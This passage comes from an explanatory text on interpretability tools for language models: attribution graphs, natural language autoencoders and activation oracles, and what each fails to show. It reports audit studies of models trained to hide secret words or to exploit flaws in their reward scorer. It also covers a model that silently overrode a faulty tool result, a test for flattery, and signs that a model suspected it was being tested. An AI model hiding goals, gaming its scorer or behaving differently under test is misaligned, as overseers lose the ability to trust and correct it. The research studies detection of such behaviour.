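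They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than the graph alone. Damaging almost any part of a network can spoil its answer, but random damage is unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features the researchers activated. Replacing the Texas features with those for places that weren't US states also worked in some cases but needed stronger changes.

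### Prompts that the graphs don't explain

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and warn that even these show only a small part of what the model was doing. Researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have worked together to replicate and extend the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features.

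Attention causes many of the failures. For example, after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this answer, but not why the model drew on that word. It was probably because the word followed "Aunt", which is also the last word of the prompt. The method can't show this because it takes the attention patterns as given. Similarly, when the model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the label "(B)" in the question, but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

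Large error terms can also hide the explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask the model for malicious software, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the team couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. The same problem is likely with other unusual inputs, which may be the ones auditors most need to explain.

The graphs normally omit inactive features, even though an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Similarly, a neuron in an image classifier can respond to the absence of a spaniel's snout. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented facts about someone, a researcher would need to know why the declining features were inactive. The team found these features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about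 an invented "Michael Batkin". This worked because they already had an idea of what to compare.

### How closely the graphs follow the model

An intervention's effects on other features are weaker evidence than the change to "Sacramento". The researchers hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the direct effects before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also tend to choose the layer at which an intervention has the largest effect. They keep the attention patterns fixed throughout, so these tests can't reveal an effect that works by changing attention.

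Their broader tests gave mixed results. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much removing the earlier feature changed the later one. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. But the errors grew over further layers, and the predicted sizes of the effects became very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. The graphs therefore seem more reliable for short chains of features than for long ones.

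A simpler graph can be less accurate. For one prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which cross-layer transcoders merged into features in the first layer. The merged graph was easier to read but hid a sequence in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the original model goes through that sequence, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

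*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separates two goals for substitutes: predicting each layer's output accurately, and preserving the model's behaviour when they replace all the original layers at once. Transcoders predicted the layer outputs about as well as versions of the model's own neurons with only a few active at a time. But when all the layers were replaced, transcoders changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than any of the neuron versions did. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders better than neurons, but their neuron baseline simply set weak activations to zero.

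These results fit Arora and colleagues' evidence that neurons can give compact circuits. They also suggest that auditors shouldn't rely on a good reconstruction score when choosing a substitute model, because small errors in each layer can add up to different behaviour.

Researchers usually interpret only part of what faithfulness scores cover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that for an earlier method by Marks and colleagues, the circuits researchers interpreted had a faithfulness score of 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour by itself.

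### Training a model to describe activations

Alternatively, a language model can describe an activation in words, which readers need much less expertise to understand. Unlike the single-neuron descriptions by Bills and colleagues, each description covers the whole representation of one token in one prompt.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. The **verbaliser** receives a representation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The **reconstructor** sees only the description and tries to recover h. Training minimises the average reconstruction error,

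L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output and E is the average over many representations and descriptions. The team reports the results as the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average representation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If the average squared distance from h̄ were 0.50 and the reconstruction error were 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

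Training the reconstructor is straightforward, because its output changes smoothly with its weights. The verbaliser outputs tokens, so the gradient can't pass back through the text. The same obstacle makes it hard to synthesise inputs for language models. The team therefore trains the verbaliser with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

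The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarise passages by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the corresponding representations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. During the main training, a further penalty helps keep the text readable.

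The first stage alone explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, and the full training raises this to 60 to 80 per cent. Opus 4.5 had access only to the passages, not the representations. A summary of the input therefore seems to account for much of the final score, and a high score doesn't show that a description reveals anything about the model's processing.

The two copies could also learn a private code in which word order or punctuation carries extra information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

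### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the next line with "rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. This suggests that the model had planned the rhyme, although the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

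When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbaliser on the line break in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the description also mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this mattered for the output, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions back into representations. If Δ is the edited reconstruction minus the original one, they replaced the model's representation h with

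h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the method succeeded only about half the time, and some results were incoherent, such as a hunger like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The test shows that the edited words correspond to a direction that influences the rhyme. It doesn't confirm the rest of the description. Adding a direction associated with "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write that word anywhere.

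A second experiment reduces this concern. The team asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number in a prompt that also said even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting direction, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction. The edit contained no numbers, so its effect must have been less direct than promoting a particular word. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

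### False claims in the descriptions

The descriptions often contain plainly false claims about the prompt. One description of the couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's output included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle.

Most false claims were at least related to the passage, and claims about its general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to be a reliable test of individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstruction improved.

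A reader can check these claims against the prompt, but not a claim that the model was planning something or had noticed an error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and test the important ones in other ways.

In one case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose correct answer was 491 and a tool that wrongly returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still processing the question. The final answer depended more on this earlier result than on the tool's.

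Descriptions can also help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a test in which automated auditors investigated a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. Auditors using the verbaliser identified this motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, even without access to the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for those using other interpretability tools. The verbaliser started as a copy of the model being audited, so it may have drawn partly on information in its own weights.

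### Asking questions about an activation

A verbaliser describes whatever helps the reconstruction, which may not include what an auditor wants to know. **Activation oracles** let the auditor ask specific questions about representations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a copy of the language model to answer such questions. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The program rescales the representations to the same length as those of the placeholders, then adds them to the placeholders' representations in an early layer.

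The oracle trains on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about hidden instructions that the studied model received, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In a third task, the oracle predicts the tokens just before or after the position a representation came from.

To test whether oracles could find information that wasn't in the text, the team used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The word never appeared in the prompt or the model's reply, so the oracle couldn't have found it just by recovering the text.

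An oracle's answers sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways of estimating confidence on the secret-word task. The last three rows of the table give the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

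| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, answering freely | 41% | 23% | 22% | 43% |
| Accuracy, choosing from 20 words | 65% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
| Confidence the oracle states as a number | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 free answers | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Probability when choosing from 20 words | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

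An oracle's stated confidence is uninformative, since one oracle gave a confidence of 100 to almost every answer. Having the oracle score a list of 20 candidate words gave the best measure of confidence. It also greatly improved accuracy, because free answers were often generic words such as "secret". But an auditor looking for an unknown cue has no such list and would have to rely on agreement among repeated answers.

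Keeping only the answers on which repeated samples agree can greatly improve accuracy, but it can also discard most of the answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that an oracle was right about the secret word 46.6 per cent of the time. When they kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, but fewer than a fifth of the cases remained.

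### Oracles with blind spots

Repeated answers won't help if an oracle has learned not to report something. It might seem sensible to train an oracle on the very model one suspects, so that it becomes familiar with that model's representations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can backfire. They trained versions of one model to hide words such as "leaf" and "moon", then trained oracles on the representations of different versions. These are the results for models that had learned only to hide a word while giving helpful hints:

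| Model whose representations the oracle trained on | Oracle names the exact word |
|---|---|
| Original model, with no secret | 94% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% |

The oracle's own hidden layers still contained the information, since a simple classifier trained on them could identify the word. When the researchers removed the effects of fine-tuning from some of the oracle's middle layers, it gave the word a higher probability again.

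A plausible explanation is that the hidden word left a trace in every training example, so it never helped the oracle tell one example from another. The problem was smaller in models trained to refuse questions about the secret, but all the oracles did worse on those models.

Training the oracle on a clean version of the model would avoid this blind spot, but an auditor may not have one. If a habit developed during the model's original training, there may be no earlier version without it.

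### Recovering the prompt without explaining the answer

An oracle can also give a correct answer that reveals nothing about the model's processing. Suppose an oracle receives a representation from the Dallas prompt and answers "Texas". The model may have represented Texas and used it to reach "Austin", or represented Texas without using it. Or the oracle, which is also a language model, may have recovered the word "Dallas" and inferred the state itself.

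*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) calls this last possibility **text inversion**, where an oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the representation and answers from that text. Oracles should be good at this, because about 600,000 of their million training examples involve predicting nearby tokens.

To rule out text inversion, the team looked for cases in which the text was the same but the model's state should differ. They gave a model problems that were either complete or missing essential information, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They found 54 short phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in its reasoning about both kinds of problem. Given only the representations of these phrases, the oracle produced the same answer for the complete and incomplete versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified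 what was missing.

In another experiment, the researchers selected points where a model stopped and reconsidered its reasoning, and asked the oracle why. They then changed the earlier reasoning so that the model stopped for a different reason, without changing the tokens that the oracle examined. In 15 edited examples, the oracle sometimes updated its answer correctly, but every correct update repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

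The oracle's general knowledge can mislead an auditor too. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop version of the study, describes tests on Chinese models that avoid politically sensitive topics. An oracle sometimes revealed more of the censored information when it was given no representations than when it was given them. It had learned the facts during its own training, so its answers weren't evidence that it had read them from the other model. The paper recommends always including a test without representations.

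Oracles use information about the model's internal state, not only the text. Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" direction to a model's representations, and the oracle detected the change before it visibly affected the model's writing. However, a direction that researchers add may be easier to detect than an ordinary reasoning step.

Bauer and colleagues attribute some of the poor results to how researchers score yes-or-no answers. Some oracles answer "No" to almost everything but assign "Yes" a higher probability when it is correct. On a test of whether a model had changed its answer to please the user, one oracle's accuracy was 50 per cent, but its probabilities for "Yes" ranked a true case above a false one 83 per cent of the time. Jakkli and colleagues had already used a ranking measure in a similar test and got only 0.60, so scoring may not fully explain the poor results.

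Bauer and colleagues also changed the training questions. They split a model's reasoning into two parts, gave the oracle representations from only the first part, and had another language model write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. Together with other changes, this made the oracle's answers less vague and reduced the number of invented details, although the team says these remain frequent. These questions make text inversion less useful, but it can still help because a model's next steps are often partly predictable from what it has already written.

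Natural language autoencoders have a similar weakness. Their descriptions sometimes copy sentences from the prompt, though the length limit prevents them from copying a long prompt in full. The problem is most serious for claims about what a model has noticed but not mentioned. Anthropic reports that descriptions contained signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test for 26 per cent of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. But the verbaliser, a version of Claude, could recover enough of the problem to recognise the benchmark even if the original model hadn't.

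Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer things that the representation doesn't contain. They found that making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs of suspicion in the descriptions. This doesn't show whether the suspicion was in the representation or inferred by the verbaliser, because changing the prompts also changes the text that a verbaliser could recover. In another experiment, they added a direction associated with being tested to the model's representations, and the signs of suspicion increased. This shows that the verbaliser responds to such a direction when it is present, but not that the model used it to decide how to behave.

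For the model that ranks job applications, too, an oracle that mentions the school's favourite phrase may only have recovered it from the letter, whether or not the phrase affected the ranking. An attribution graph could suggest a path from the phrase to the ranking, unless error terms or attention hid it. The auditor could then suppress the features on that path in the original model and see whether the applicant's rank changed.
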